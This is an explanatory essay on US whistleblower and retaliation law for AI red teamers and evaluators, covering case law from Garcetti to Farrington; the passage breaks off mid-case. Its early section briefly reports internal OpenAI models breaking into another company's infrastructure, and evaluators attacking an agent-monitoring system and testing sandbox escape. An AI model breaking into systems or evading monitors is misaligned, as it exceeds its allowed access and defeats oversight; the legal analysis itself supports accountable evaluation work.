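# Legal protection for AI red teamers and evaluators who report what they were hired to find

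## Who tests AI systems, and how a retaliation claim works

Companies that build advanced AI systems pay people to find out what can go wrong with them. A red teamer attacks or misuses a system, with permission, to find its dangers. For example, a red teamer might try to get a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, or get a coding agent to break out of the sealed environment it runs in. Evaluators, a term that includes red teamers, test more broadly what a system can do and how it behaves.

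An evaluator's finding can delay a valuable release, so evaluators have some reason to fear for their jobs. Whistleblower protections are meant to reduce that fear. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines them as legal safeguards that prohibit retaliation against people, generally employees, who report misconduct or other wrongdoing within an organisation. The familiar whistleblower is an accountant or engineer who comes across something wrong and goes outside their normal duties to report it. Evaluators, however, are hired to find and report danger. US lawyers call a report made as part of the job "duty speech", and some courts have held that it is not whistleblowing.

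### Four kinds of evaluator

Whistleblower protection is a form of employment law that governs what an employer may do to an employee, as the Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* explains. Two people who run the same test on the same model can therefore have quite different rights, depending on who employs them.

The simplest case is a tester who works for the developer. That company pays her, receives her findings and can dismiss her, so both the retaliation and the legal claim involve only her and the company.

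An individual contractor does similar work under a contract for services, perhaps for a single round of red teaming before a release. The developer can end the arrangement by letting the contract lapse or closing an account. *The California Report* treats the coverage of contractors as a central open question, because wider protection may bring more accountability but developers may have to build extra reporting channels to provide it. Volunteers whom a developer invites to attack a model are even less likely to be protected. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that the bills before Congress cover only people a company pays, while a developer can cut off an invited red teamer under its terms of service.

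Some testers work for an outside organisation rather than the developer. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent one staff member to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its internal models had broken into another company's infrastructure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes both visits and argues that such evaluators need protection from both the developer and their own organisation, since either might punish them.

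The second danger is that a developer could use its control over the work to pressure the testing organisation, and leave the organisation to deal with its employee. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that the leading developers largely decide what outsiders assess, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that outside assessors need a developer's goodwill to get access to its future models, and so may feel pressure to avoid unwelcome findings. More people will soon be in this position, because an Illinois law of July 2026 requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

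Government testers work for a public body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce. The Whistleblower Protection Act or a sector-specific law protects most career staff in the executive branch. *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a guide from the US House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, lists the exceptions, which include political appointees and people whose posts carry significant policy-determining, advocating or advisory duties.

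### At-will employment and the patchwork of statutes

In every American state but Montana, private-sector employment is at-will by default, which means the employer may dismiss a worker at any time, without notice and for any reason or none, unless a contract or a law forbids that reason. To win, a dismissed tester therefore needs a law that forbids dismissal for the kind of report she made. It isn't enough to show that the dismissal was unjust, or even that she was right about the model.

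No single federal law protects all workers from retaliation for reporting wrongdoing. Congress has legislated one industry at a time, often after a disaster. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report fraud on shareholders, followed the collapse of Enron. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists other laws covering nuclear energy (1978), the federal government (1989), airlines (2000) and Wall Street (2010). In 2012, the Congressional Research Service's *Whistleblower Protections Under Federal Law* counted at least 18 federal statutes with whistleblower provisions for private-sector workers. The laws differ on who may claim, what they may report and how soon they must act. A worker has 30 days to file a complaint under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, while a federal employee has three years under the Whistleblower Protection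 Act.

The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds notes that technology workers have no dedicated statute and must try to fit their case into another, such as the Occupational Safety and Health Act or Sarbanes-Oxley. Neither law obviously covers a report that an AI model could help someone attack a power grid. State laws fill some of the gap, but they too often protect only reports of lawbreaking. The *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), published by AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI insiders, criticizes this limit because workers cannot report a violation if no law prohibits the conduct. According to the guide, only a few states protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to the public.

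### One finding, four reports

Suppose a tester finds that a model due for release fails the safety threshold that its developer has published. She takes the finding further in four steps:

1. She files it with her manager, as her job requires.
2. When the manager overrules her, she takes it to senior leadership.
3. She sends it to a public authority.
4. She publishes it.

The developer then dismisses her.

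The legal character of the same finding changes as it moves through these steps. Step 1 is only a job-duty report. Step 2 may still be part of the job, depending on the company's procedures, though going over a manager's head starts to look like a complaint. Step 3 takes the information outside the company. Step 4 takes it outside official channels, where few of the statutes apply and a confidentiality agreement may well forbid the disclosure.

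*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) works through a similar case. A routine safety evaluation shows that a new model, with a little manipulation, will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could get around, publicly misdescribes the test results and releases the model. An employee reports the results in confidence to a government agency, and the company fires her. Bullock and Arnold think it highly uncertain that the company has broken any law, and doubtful that the employee would have any legal recourse. They wrote before California passed SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI developers, which changes the answer for some employees in the state.

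A developer's published threshold gives the tester limited help because it is company policy, and missing it is not in itself unlawful. The laws that protect warnings of danger don't use it as their test either. LawAI, the institute where Bullock and Arnold work, points to the rules for federal employees, railroad workers and employees in Illinois, which all depend on how serious the danger is rather than on whether the employer broke its own policy. The failed threshold is good evidence of danger, but a report that says only "the model scored above the limit" leaves out what the model could do to people and how likely that is, which are the facts that matter under these laws.

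### The elements of a claim

OSHA, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, investigates retaliation complaints under 25 federal statutes. Its manual for investigators sets out four elements of a claim: the employee engaged in protected activity, the employer knew or suspected it, the employee suffered an adverse action, and the protected activity caused that action. The person complaining must first be someone the statute allows to claim, and the employer can raise a defence once the four elements are shown.

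For a retaliation claim, the statute must cover both the worker and the company. The differences between the four kinds of evaluator matter most for this requirement. SB 53, for instance, protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. That wording seems to cover an evaluator on the payroll, but OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* notes that it leaves out contractors and external auditors.

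Next, the worker must have made a protected disclosure, meaning a report whose subject, recipient and manner all satisfy the statute. Under most of the laws that OSHA enforces, she needs only a reasonable belief, held in good faith, so her claim does not fail just because a later test clears the model. Some statutes protect reports to a supervisor, some protect only reports to named public bodies, and some extend protection to reports made to the press.

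The employer's knowledge is usually easy to prove for an internal report and harder for a confidential one, but it is enough to show that the employer suspected the employee. The OSHA manual gives the example of a complaint about the only lathe in a plant, where the company can work out that the only lathe operator made it. A tester who sends her finding to an agency at step 3 is often in a similar position, because so few people knew the result. If an executive who didn't know of the report dismisses her on the advice of a supervisor who did, and who wanted her out because of it, the law attributes the supervisor's knowledge and motive to the executive.

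An adverse action is anything that could dissuade a reasonable employee from making such a report. Dismissal qualifies, and a move to duller work, a missed promotion or a bad reference may too. But the laws generally do not protect a whistleblower from a retaliatory internal investigation unless it ends in something like a dismissal.

A report is a but-for cause of a dismissal if the dismissal would not have happened without it. It need not be the only cause. If the company fired the tester over her report and a missed deadline together, and would have tolerated either alone, then both are but-for causes. The OSHA manual describes the Supreme Court's test correctly, but in the same passage it mistakenly adds that the report must have been "independently sufficient", which is harder to prove. A contributing factor is easier to prove than a but-for cause, because the report need only have affected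 the decision in some way, alone or along with other things.

Once the employee has shown that much, the burden moves to the employer, which can avoid liability by proving that it would have taken the same action had there been no report. This is called the same-action defence. Under the contributing-factor statutes, the employer must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, which OSHA explains as "highly probable or reasonably certain". That is well above the ordinary civil standard, the preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. The statutes OSHA enforces divide as follows.

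| Causation standard | What the employee shows | What the employer must prove to escape | Statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | No dismissal without the report | Nothing further | 3, including the Occupational Safety and Health Act |
| Motivating factor | The report was a substantial factor | Same action, more likely than not | 6 environmental statutes |
| Contributing factor | The report affected the decision in some way | Same action, by clear and convincing evidence | 16, including Sarbanes-Oxley |

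The tests in the top and bottom rows both depend on what would have happened to the tester without the report, but they differ in who must prove it and how firmly. Suppose a judge is convinced that the report played some part in a tester's dismissal, but thinks it 60 per cent likely that the company would have let her go anyway. She loses under a but-for statute, because she has not shown that the report made the difference, but wins under a contributing-factor statute, because the company must show that it is highly probable she would have been dismissed anyway, and 60 per cent falls well short of that.

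In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court made retaliation claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act a little easier for employees to prove. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at a securities firm, had to certify that his reports reflected his own independent views. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to skew them. The supervisor, who had recently given him a strong performance review, told him to write what the business wanted and later recommended his removal, and the firm dismissed him. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the jury had not been required to find retaliatory intent, meaning something like hostility. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Sarbanes-Oxley does not require such intent and sent the case back. Under this ruling, a manager who merely finds a tester's report inconvenient,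 and bears her no ill will, can still have retaliated.

### Where a job-duty report strains the claim

Unlike most whistleblowers, an evaluator at step 1 is hired to make the report, which complicates three of the elements of a retaliation claim.

The report may not count as a disclosure, because the manager asked for a test result and a court may not see delivering one as whistleblowing. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Best Practice Whistleblower Law Standards* recommend protecting duty speech (reports made as part of the job) "without heightened scrutiny", but not every statute meets that standard. Murray's job was also to write honest reports, but he blew the whistle by complaining that colleagues were interfering with them, which went beyond the work itself. His case is therefore a much closer precedent for a tester who objects when her manager tells her to soften a result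 than for one who simply files the result and is ignored.

A retaliation claim also depends on whether the developer knew she was making a complaint. It knows about the finding because she filed it in the usual place, but it can argue that it didn't know she was complaining. A red teamer's job is to produce alarming findings, and she may file dozens in a year, so at step 1 this one looks like the rest. Going to senior leadership at step 2 makes the objection much harder to miss, particularly if she writes down that she thinks the release would be dangerous or unlawful.

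An evaluator's role weakens her case most on causation, because criticism of her report is also criticism of her work. The developer can say that it dismissed her for weak methods, an inflated severity rating or a habit of reopening settled questions, and any of these could be a real failing. Circumstantial evidence is also weaker. A dismissal soon after a report normally looks suspicious, but someone who files findings every week will always be dismissed within days of one. A manager's irritation with a finding can pass for ordinary feedback. The same-action defence depends on how the employer would have treated an otherwise identical employee who had made no protected report, and it is hard to picture an identical evaluator who reported nothing. Her best evidence may be a run of good reviews up to the finding, or a colleague who used the same methods, passed the model and kept the job.

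## Government testers: when reporting danger is the job

Testers at public agencies have two protections that private companies' employees lack. The First Amendment limits how government employers may punish employees for what they say, and the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most federal employees who report wrongdoing or danger. The Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment does not cover statements made as part of the job, but Congress amended the Act in 2012 to cover them. The Act requires some employees to prove more than others, and it is unclear which group AI testers belong to.

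### Garcetti and the official-duties test

Richard Ceballos was a deputy district attorney in Los Angeles County. In February 2000 a defence lawyer told him that the police had used an inaccurate affidavit to obtain a search warrant. Ceballos visited the site and concluded that the affidavit contained serious misrepresentations. For example, it mentioned tyre tracks on a roadway where he thought tyres could hardly have left any. He wrote his supervisors a memo recommending that they drop the case, but they continued the prosecution. By his account, they then moved him to a lesser post and a different courthouse and denied him a promotion. He sued, arguing that they had punished him for constitutionally protected speech.

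Ceballos lost 5–4 in the Supreme Court, in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006). Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that public employees who make statements "pursuant to their official duties" are not speaking as citizens, so the First Amendment does not protect them from discipline. Ceballos lost because writing such memos was part of his job for the county. The Court had previously protected speech made inside the office and speech about the speaker's work, so neither fact decided the case.

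The majority's main reason was the employer's need for control. A memo like this exists only because the job called for it, so restricting it takes away nothing the employee had as a private citizen. The employer is controlling "what the employer itself has commissioned or created". Supervisors must also ensure that official work is accurate and shows good judgement, and the majority did not want judges overseeing everyday exchanges between staff and supervisors. Kennedy added that employees who expose wrongdoing could still rely on whistleblower laws, such as the Whistleblower Protection Act.

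Justice Stevens, one of four dissenters, thought it perverse to give employees a reason to go public before talking frankly to their superiors. The majority accepted that an employee who writes to a newspaper keeps some First Amendment protection, so a tester could have more protection for a letter to the editor than for the memo it was based on.

Justice Souter, joined by Justices Stevens and Ginsburg, objected that the Constitution would protect a teacher who complains to the principal about discriminatory hiring but not a school personnel officer who makes the same complaint, because hiring is her job. He would have let courts weigh the employee's interest in speaking against the employer's interest in running its office, though only for speech about official dishonesty, deliberately unconstitutional acts, other serious wrongdoing, or threats to health and safety. A report that an AI model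 could help someone make a weapon would probably have qualified. Souter also challenged Kennedy's reassurance by pointing out that a federal appeals court had already held that the Whistleblower Protection Act did not cover statements made in the course of normal duties.

Justice Breyer thought Souter's test was too broad, because police officers, building inspectors and hospital workers deal with health and safety every day. He would have protected speech that was part of an employee's job only where professional rules and the Constitution both required it, as when a prosecutor must hand over evidence that helps the defence. AI testers have no comparable professional code and no constitutional duty to disclose, so Breyer's exception would have given them little protection.

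The Court left open how to determine what an employee's duties are, a question that could affect testers. It didn't need to decide this because Ceballos agreed that the memo was part of his duties. But it warned that employers cannot shrink employees' rights by writing very broad job descriptions, and said courts should look at what the person is actually expected to do.

The Court also declined to decide whether the rule applies to scholarship and teaching. Justice Souter had pointed out that professors at public universities speak and write as part of their official duties. A professor at a state university who attacks a commercial model and publishes the results can therefore argue that *Garcetti* does not apply to her. The argument is weaker for a university employee whose supervisor assigns her to run tests and write them up, because her position is much closer to Ceballos's. The question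 arises only at public institutions, because the First Amendment does not bind a private university or an AI company.

### Willis, Huffman and the normal-duties exclusion

Federal testers must therefore rely on the Whistleblower Protection Act to protect the reports they make as part of their job. An employee who suffers reprisal first complains to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that protects federal whistleblowers, and can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employment disputes. For many years, only the Federal Circuit, a specialised court, heard appeals from the board.

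The Act prohibited reprisal for "any disclosure" that the employee reasonably believed to show a breach of the law, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, an abuse of authority, or gross mismanagement or waste. That wording does not exclude reports that the employee was paid to make, but the Federal Circuit excluded them in two steps.

William Willis reviewed whether farms followed their conservation plans for the Department of Agriculture, and he reported that seven did not. The Federal Circuit denied him protection in *Willis v. Department of Agriculture* (Gajarsa, 1998). The court later explained in *Mestan v. International Boundary* that his report was not a protected disclosure because deciding whether farms complied was his assigned work. An AI evaluator at a government agency is in a similar position, because the agency asked for the report and the report is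 about a private party's conduct or product.

Kenneth Huffman was an Assistant Inspector General at the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. He sent his boss, the Inspector General, four memos alleging improper hiring, a wasteful contract and other problems, some of them about the boss himself, and he later lost his post. In *Huffman v. OPM* (Dyk, 2001), the court held that a complaint to a supervisor was not a disclosure if it was about the supervisor's own conduct, but could be if it was about someone else's. A report made as part of the employee's normal duties was not covered if it went through normal channels.

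Under the last rule, an employee could still gain protection by sending the report outside normal channels. Under *Huffman*, a federal tester who filed a finding with her manager had no claim if he punished her for it. If she took the same finding to a congressional committee that did not normally receive her work, she might have one. Five days after the decision, Elaine Kaplan, the head of the Office of Special Counsel, issued a statement titled *Special Counsel Expresses Concern Over Court's Narrow Interpretation* (2001), but her office still had to apply the ruling. According to the Federal Circuit (2010), when an auditor named Layton complained that Army personnel had retaliated over an audit report, the office cited *Huffman* and found that the audit was part of his assigned work and that he had reported it through normal channels.

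### Congress's two amendments

In 2012 Congress overrode these decisions with the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act. The Act added section 2302(f)(2) to Title 5 of the US Code, which stated that a disclosure made in the normal course of duties is not excluded from protection if the agency acted "in reprisal for" it. Employees who make such disclosures must prove more than ordinary whistleblowers under the Act, who need to show only that their disclosure was a contributing factor in the agency's action. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012* (2012) described the extra requirement as a "slightly higher burden".

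The committee had auditors and investigators in mind. An agency judges an auditor largely by her record of finding wrongdoing, so almost any decision about her career is in some sense a response to her disclosures. If the law barred every action taken because of a disclosure, the agency would find it hard to supervise her. But the committee also wanted to protect an auditor whose agency punished her for "refusing to water down a report".

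AI testing shows that the problem the committee described is real. Suppose a government tester reports that a model can write working malware, and her supervisor reprimands her after discovering that a bug in her scoring code inflated the result. The report was clearly a contributing factor in the reprimand. The same-action defence may not protect the agency, because without the report there would have been nothing to reprimand her for. The agency might still argue that no reasonable person would have believed the result, but some honest errors are reasonable and still deserve criticism.

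The 2012 wording was too broad for this purpose because it applied to any employee who reported something in the normal course of duties. One of the board's administrative judges, who make the initial decisions in its cases, imposed the extra burden on a Forest Service purchasing agent. The Office of Special Counsel asked Congress to clarify the provision, and in December 2017 Congress restricted it to people whose "principal job function" is "to regularly investigate and disclose wrongdoing".

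The Merit Systems Protection Board explained how to apply those words in *Salazar v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2022). Anthony Salazar supervised drivers and vehicles for the department in Los Angeles. In October 2013 he reported that an outreach programme for veterans kept vehicle keys and fuel cards in a room that nearly anyone could enter. Thirty of the programme's 88 vehicles were missing, and he knew of suspected fraud on ten of the cards. An internal inquiry faulted his supervisor, who received a letter of counselling and held Salazar partly responsible for it. The supervisor then delayed Salazar's training, rewrote his performance standards, placed him on a performance plan and proposed his removal. The department dismissed him in February 2015.

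An administrative judge used the 2012 wording, required Salazar to prove a retaliatory motive and ruled that he had not. The board held that the 2017 wording applied, even though the events came earlier, because it only clarified what Congress had meant in 2012. Salazar had reported the missing vehicles as part of his normal duties, but investigating wrongdoing was not his principal job. His position description mentioned conducting "audits as directed", but the board gave that little weight because nothing showed that the department regularly asked him for audits or that his post existed for that purpose.

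The change of rule made a large difference, even though the evidence was the same. Under the ordinary test, Salazar could show that his report was a contributing factor in his dismissal by showing only that the officials knew of it and acted within one to two years. The board found that he had done so and sent the case back for the judge to decide whether the department could prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway.

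### Farrington v. Department of Transportation

Kim Farrington's job was much closer to investigation. She was a cabin safety inspector at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and her work included overseeing AirTran Airways' training of flight attendants. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, by her lawyer, Guyer (2025), gives her account. On 26 March 2003, an AirTran Boeing 717 made an emergency landing at LaGuardia Airport in New York with smoke on board. The flight attendants struggled with the tail cone exit during the evacuation, and passengers were hurt, one seriously. Farrington concluded that AirTran had been training its crews on a mock-up of a different aircraft, the DC-9, in breach of federal rules.

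She reported her concerns four times. In May 2003 she sent a written report to her Division Manager, who was four or five levels above her. She gave a copy to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates air accidents, and answered questions from its investigators. On 17 June she spoke to the Division Manager after a staff meeting.

According to the petition, AirTran asked the FAA that day to take her off its training programme. Within a month the FAA had restricted her duties, and by September it had stopped her from communicating directly with the airline. In February 2004 a psychiatric evaluation diagnosed an adjustment disorder caused by work stress and recommended reassigning her. That August the FAA proposed to remove her, saying she was unavailable for duty.

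Farrington's case reached the Merit Systems Protection Board in 2009, and an administrative judge dismissed it the next year under *Huffman*. The board revived it in July 2012 because the parties disagreed about whether her reports to the Division Manager had gone through normal channels. Congress changed the law four months later. A new judge held a two-day hearing in 2013, but the recording was almost inaudible and the court reporter died before anyone had made a usable transcript. The judge eventually ruled against her.

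The board upheld that ruling on 15 March 2023, in an order that Guyer attached to the petition. It held that all four of her reports fell within her normal duties. For the reports to the NTSB, the board relied mainly on her position description, which said she would investigate aircraft accidents and take part in cabin-safety investigations. The NTSB had opened an investigation into the AirTran accident, so talking to its staff was part of her work.

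The board found the reports to the Division Manager harder to assess. Farrington testified that she had never before taken a work issue to him, and no one had told her she had a duty to do so. But she had learned everything in the written report through her work, inspectors commonly took unresolved disagreements to higher levels, and the agency had answered her formally. The Division Manager also invited inspectors to speak with him after staff meetings, and they routinely did. The board concluded that she had used normal channels throughout.

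The board then asked whether the agency had acted with "an improper, retaliatory motive" and agreed with the judge that Farrington had not proved that it had. Her claim therefore failed before the agency had to prove anything, and the board did not decide whether her reports were a contributing factor or whether the agency would have taken the same steps without them.

The order is weakest on Farrington's "principal job function." The judge had found that the special rule covered her because her job was to ensure compliance with aviation rules and to investigate and report wrongdoing. The board repeated that finding without adding its own analysis, then considered whether the four reports were part of her normal duties, which is a separate requirement. Three months earlier, the board had held that the special rule did not apply to Salazar, even though his reports were also part of his normal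 duties.

No higher court explained its view of the board's reasoning. The Federal Circuit's *Farrington v. Department of Transportation* (2025) says only "affirmed" and cites the rule that lets the court decide appeals without an opinion. Guyer asked the Supreme Court to review both that practice and the board's reading of "normal course of duties". He argued that overseeing training was Farrington's routine work, but that she wrote a long critique after an accident and took it to outside investigators on her own initiative. The Court refused to hear the case on 24 November 2025, as the Fed Circuit Blog's *Farrington v. Department of Transportation* (2025) records. That refusal did not endorse the board's decision, and the board had marked its own order as non-precedential. A later tester can still ask a judge to decide the question differently, although Farrington, an experienced safety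 inspector, lost on it.

### How much higher is "slightly higher"?

Two US senators and three whistleblower and public-interest groups supported Farrington's petition. In *Brief of Amici Curiae Senators Charles Grassley and Ron Wyden*, Grassley and Wyden (2025) argued that the board had applied the special rule to too many people and made it too hard to satisfy. Grassley co-wrote the 1989 Act and was an original sponsor of the 2012 amendment.

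The senators would apply the rule only to the few employees whom an agency specifically commissions to report wrongdoing by their colleagues or superiors, such as someone in an Inspector General's office. It would not cover Farrington, because she inspected an airline. The senators also criticised the board for relying on her formal position description when *Garcetti* had warned courts against doing so.

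They read "in reprisal for" as a motivating-factor test, like the one in federal discrimination law. The employee would have to show that retaliation was one of the agency's motives, and the agency would then have to prove its same-action defence by clear and convincing evidence. They argued that the board's approach makes that defence pointless, because whether the employee proves retaliation already decides the case.

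Their point about scope is stronger than their point about the burden. The 2017 amendment was meant to narrow the rule, and the board barely explained why the rule still covered Farrington. But the Senate committee that called the burden "slightly higher" also described it as proof of an improper, retaliatory motive, which is almost exactly what the board required. The claim that the defence becomes pointless is also slightly overstated. An agency with a retaliatory motive can also have a separate reason that would have led it to the same decision, such as a budget cut that closed the employee's whole unit. The board's order lets an agency prove this, but only after the employee has proved motive.

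The senators are on firmer ground about the practical effect. Direct proof of motive is rare, because few managers write down that they are punishing someone for a report. The judge in Salazar's case looked instead at five kinds of circumstantial evidence:

- what the officials knew, and when they acted
- how strong their stated reasons were
- whether the report criticised them personally
- whether they had any other motive to retaliate
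- how they treated similar employees who had reported nothing

An agency normally holds most of this evidence. The agency must use that evidence to justify itself under the ordinary rule, but under the special rule the employee has to obtain it and build her case from it.

### A tester at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Suppose a career employee at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation finds that a company's unreleased model can guide a novice through an attack on a water system. She reports this to her manager, as her job requires. Six months later the agency dismisses her for poor performance. (A contractor's employee who ran the same test would have to rely on a different law.)

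Her finding could be a protected disclosure, because the Act covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety even when no one has broken a rule. It should not matter that the danger comes from a private company, because *Willis* also concerned private parties and Congress overrode the decision to deny Willis protection.

How much a government tester must prove depends on whether her principal job is to investigate and disclose "wrongdoing". A dangerous capability is a property of a product, and the developer may have broken no law and hidden nothing, so it is not wrongdoing in the everyday sense. On this reading she is a scientist who measures products, and the ordinary rule applies to her. The Senate committee's examples, auditors and investigators, look for people who have done something wrong. The senators' brief also supports this reading, since she is not reporting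 on her colleagues or superiors.

The government could answer that "wrongdoing" is shorthand for everything on the Act's list. The board used the word this way in *Salazar*, referring to gross mismanagement and "the other categories of wrongdoing" in the statute. One of those categories is a substantial and specific danger to the public. If her post exists to find such dangers, her principal job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing in that sense. *Farrington* also helps the government, because the special rule in that case covered someone who inspected a private company.

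The everyday reading seems better. Congress wrote "wrongdoing" in 2017 to narrow the rule, and the board's phrase in *Salazar* was a passing description in a case about something else. Farrington also enforced regulations, so her finding at AirTran was a suspected breach. A tester who measures capabilities that no rule forbids has no breach to find. But the answer could change if she spends most of her time checking whether developers told the government the truth about their safety tests, because that work is much more like an auditor's.

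The table shows what each possibility would mean for the dismissed tester, assuming that her report is otherwise protected.

| Rule | What she must prove about the cause | What the agency must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | The report was a contributing factor | Same action without the report, by clear and convincing evidence |
| Special rule, as the board applied it to Farrington | The agency had a retaliatory motive | Nothing, unless she first proves motive |
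| Special rule, as Grassley and Wyden read it | Retaliation was a motivating factor | Same action without the report, by clear and convincing evidence |

Under the ordinary contributing-factor test, her manager's knowledge of the report and the six-month gap would be enough to put the burden on the agency, even for a tester who files findings every week. Under the board's version of the special rule, the same timing is only one piece of evidence, and an agency with a plausible complaint about her methods would probably win.

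She can get a hearing without settling this question first. After *Salazar*, the Merit Systems Protection Board held in a precedential decision that the special rule does not limit its power to hear a whistleblower's appeal. If she loses there, Congress now lets her appeal to federal appeals courts besides the Federal Circuit, and those courts need not follow the Federal Circuit's reading.

Even if the special rule covers her job, it applies only to reports she makes in the normal course of her duties. A briefing to another agency that regularly receives her results would probably count as normal after *Farrington*, but an unrequested letter to a congressional committee or an interview with a newspaper probably would not. The Act can protect a disclosure to the press if the information is not classified and no statute forbids its release, and Grassley and Wyden cite a 2015 case in which the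 Supreme Court protected an air marshal who had gone to the media. The tester could therefore face a lighter burden of proof after talking to a reporter than after talking to her manager, which is close to the incentive Stevens called perverse in *Garcetti*.

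## Private employers: the manager rule and the notice requirement

Testers at a private AI developer depend on statutes that each cover a particular subject, because the First Amendment and the Whistleblower Protection Act do not protect them. Federal courts have read two limits into some of these statutes, and both restrict protection for reports that employees make as part of their jobs. Under the manager rule, which comes from wage law, an employee is protected only if she steps outside her job and acts against her employer. The notice requirement, which comes from the law against defrauding the government, requires compliance staff to show that the employer knew they were doing more than their job.

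The main cases are about overtime, sexual harassment and background checks. They matter to evaluators because a judge interpreting a new AI law will probably look to older retaliation cases. Occasionally they could apply directly, as when an evaluator reports possible employment discrimination after finding that her employer's own recruitment software rejects women.

### McKenzie v. Renberg's

Lori McKenzie was the personnel director of Renberg's, a company in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and her job included monitoring its compliance with wage law. In August 1991 a colleague brought back materials from a seminar, which led McKenzie to conclude that the company might be underpaying staff for overtime. On 4 September she told the company's lawyer and its president, Robert Renberg, about the possible underpayment. Eight days later a security officer began investigating her at Robert Renberg's request.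 On 20 September Renberg dismissed her, saying he had lost confidence in her.

She sued under the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal wage law, which prohibits retaliation against an employee who has "filed any complaint". The company said that it had dismissed her for disclosing confidential information and for notarising a contract for sexual favours between two colleagues. She said she had not read the contract. The jury rejected both of the company's explanations and found that she would have kept her job if she had not made the report. The trial judge overturned the verdict because the contract alone would have justified dismissing her.

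In *McKenzie v. Renberg's* (Ebel, 1996), the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for six western and central states, held that the trial judge was wrong because a company cannot escape liability by pointing to a good reason for dismissal if it acted for a different one. McKenzie still lost because, Judge Ebel wrote, she "never crossed the line" between doing her job and making a personal complaint. His court had already extended the wage law to informal complaints at work, but he held that it protects only people who assert rights against the company. McKenzie had warned the company that others might sue it, which was part of her job. To be protected, she would have had to bring or threaten a claim, actively help other employees assert their rights, or do something else that could reasonably be seen as asserting those rights.

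The jury had accepted McKenzie's account of why she lost her job, and the trial judge had at one point set her award at about $102,000, but she received nothing because of the manager rule. Courts still apply the rule in wage cases. In *Daryl Webb v. McPherson Contractors, Inc* (2022), the Kansas Court of Appeals rejected a human resources director's claim because he had been acting in his managerial role.

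### Brush v. Sears

Some courts then applied the manager rule to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits employment discrimination. Janet Brush was responsible for loss prevention at 20 Sears stores. In September 2007 an assistant store manager complained to Brush that the store's manager was sexually harassing her. Sears assigned Brush and a colleague to investigate. In a second interview, which Brush conducted alone, the woman said the manager had raped her several times. She did not want the police or her husband to know.

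Brush reported this and repeatedly urged Sears to call the police. Sears dismissed the store manager but did not call the police. In November it dismissed Brush too, saying she had broken its rules for investigations by meeting the woman alone, suggesting to her that she had been raped, and failing to obtain video evidence. Brush's former boss said he believed Sears had dismissed her for uncovering and opposing the rapes.

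The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, ruled against Brush in *Brush v. Sears Holdings Corporation* (Fay, 2012) for two reasons. First, Title VII protects people who oppose unlawful employment practices, but Brush's dispute with Sears was over how to run an investigation. Second, Judge Fay adopted the manager rule, under which Brush had no claim because investigating harassment and reporting the results was her job. The first reason alone would have decided the case, since Brush identified no law that required Sears to call the police.

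Brush asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the manager rule applies to Title VII. According to SCOTUSblog's *Brush v. Sears Holding Corp*, her petition described a three-way split among the appeals courts and said the Ninth Circuit had a reverse rule that excluded managers who acted outside their duties. The Court declined to hear the case in January 2013.

### The courts that refused the rule

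Neil DeMasters counselled employees at Carilion, a hospital company. In 2008 a colleague complained to him of sexual harassment by a manager. DeMasters told the man this was harassment under the company's policy, passed the complaint to human resources with his permission, and later told the department it was handling the case badly. The man eventually sued, and Carilion settled. According to DeMasters, managers then asked him why he had not taken "the pro-employer side", and the company dismissed him two days later.

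A trial judge threw out DeMasters's claim, partly because counselling staff and passing on their complaints was his job. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and neighbouring states, revived it in *DeMasters v. Carilion Clinic* (Krause, 2015). Judge Krause compared the wage law, which protects people who have filed a complaint or taken part in a proceeding, with Title VII, which protects anyone who has "opposed" an unlawful employment practice. Title VII's wording is much broader and does not depend on the employee's job description. The Sixth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2000, in a case about a university's affirmative action official.

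The Eleventh Circuit abandoned the rule ten years after *Brush*, which did not bind later judges because the court had not published it as precedent. Marie Patterson was a human resources manager at Georgia Pacific. In June 2017 she testified in a lawsuit against her previous employer, a health system, where she had advised her bosses to hold off dismissing pregnant employees. Georgia Pacific's human resources director asked whether she had supported the health system or gone against it. A week later Georgia Pacific dismissed her.

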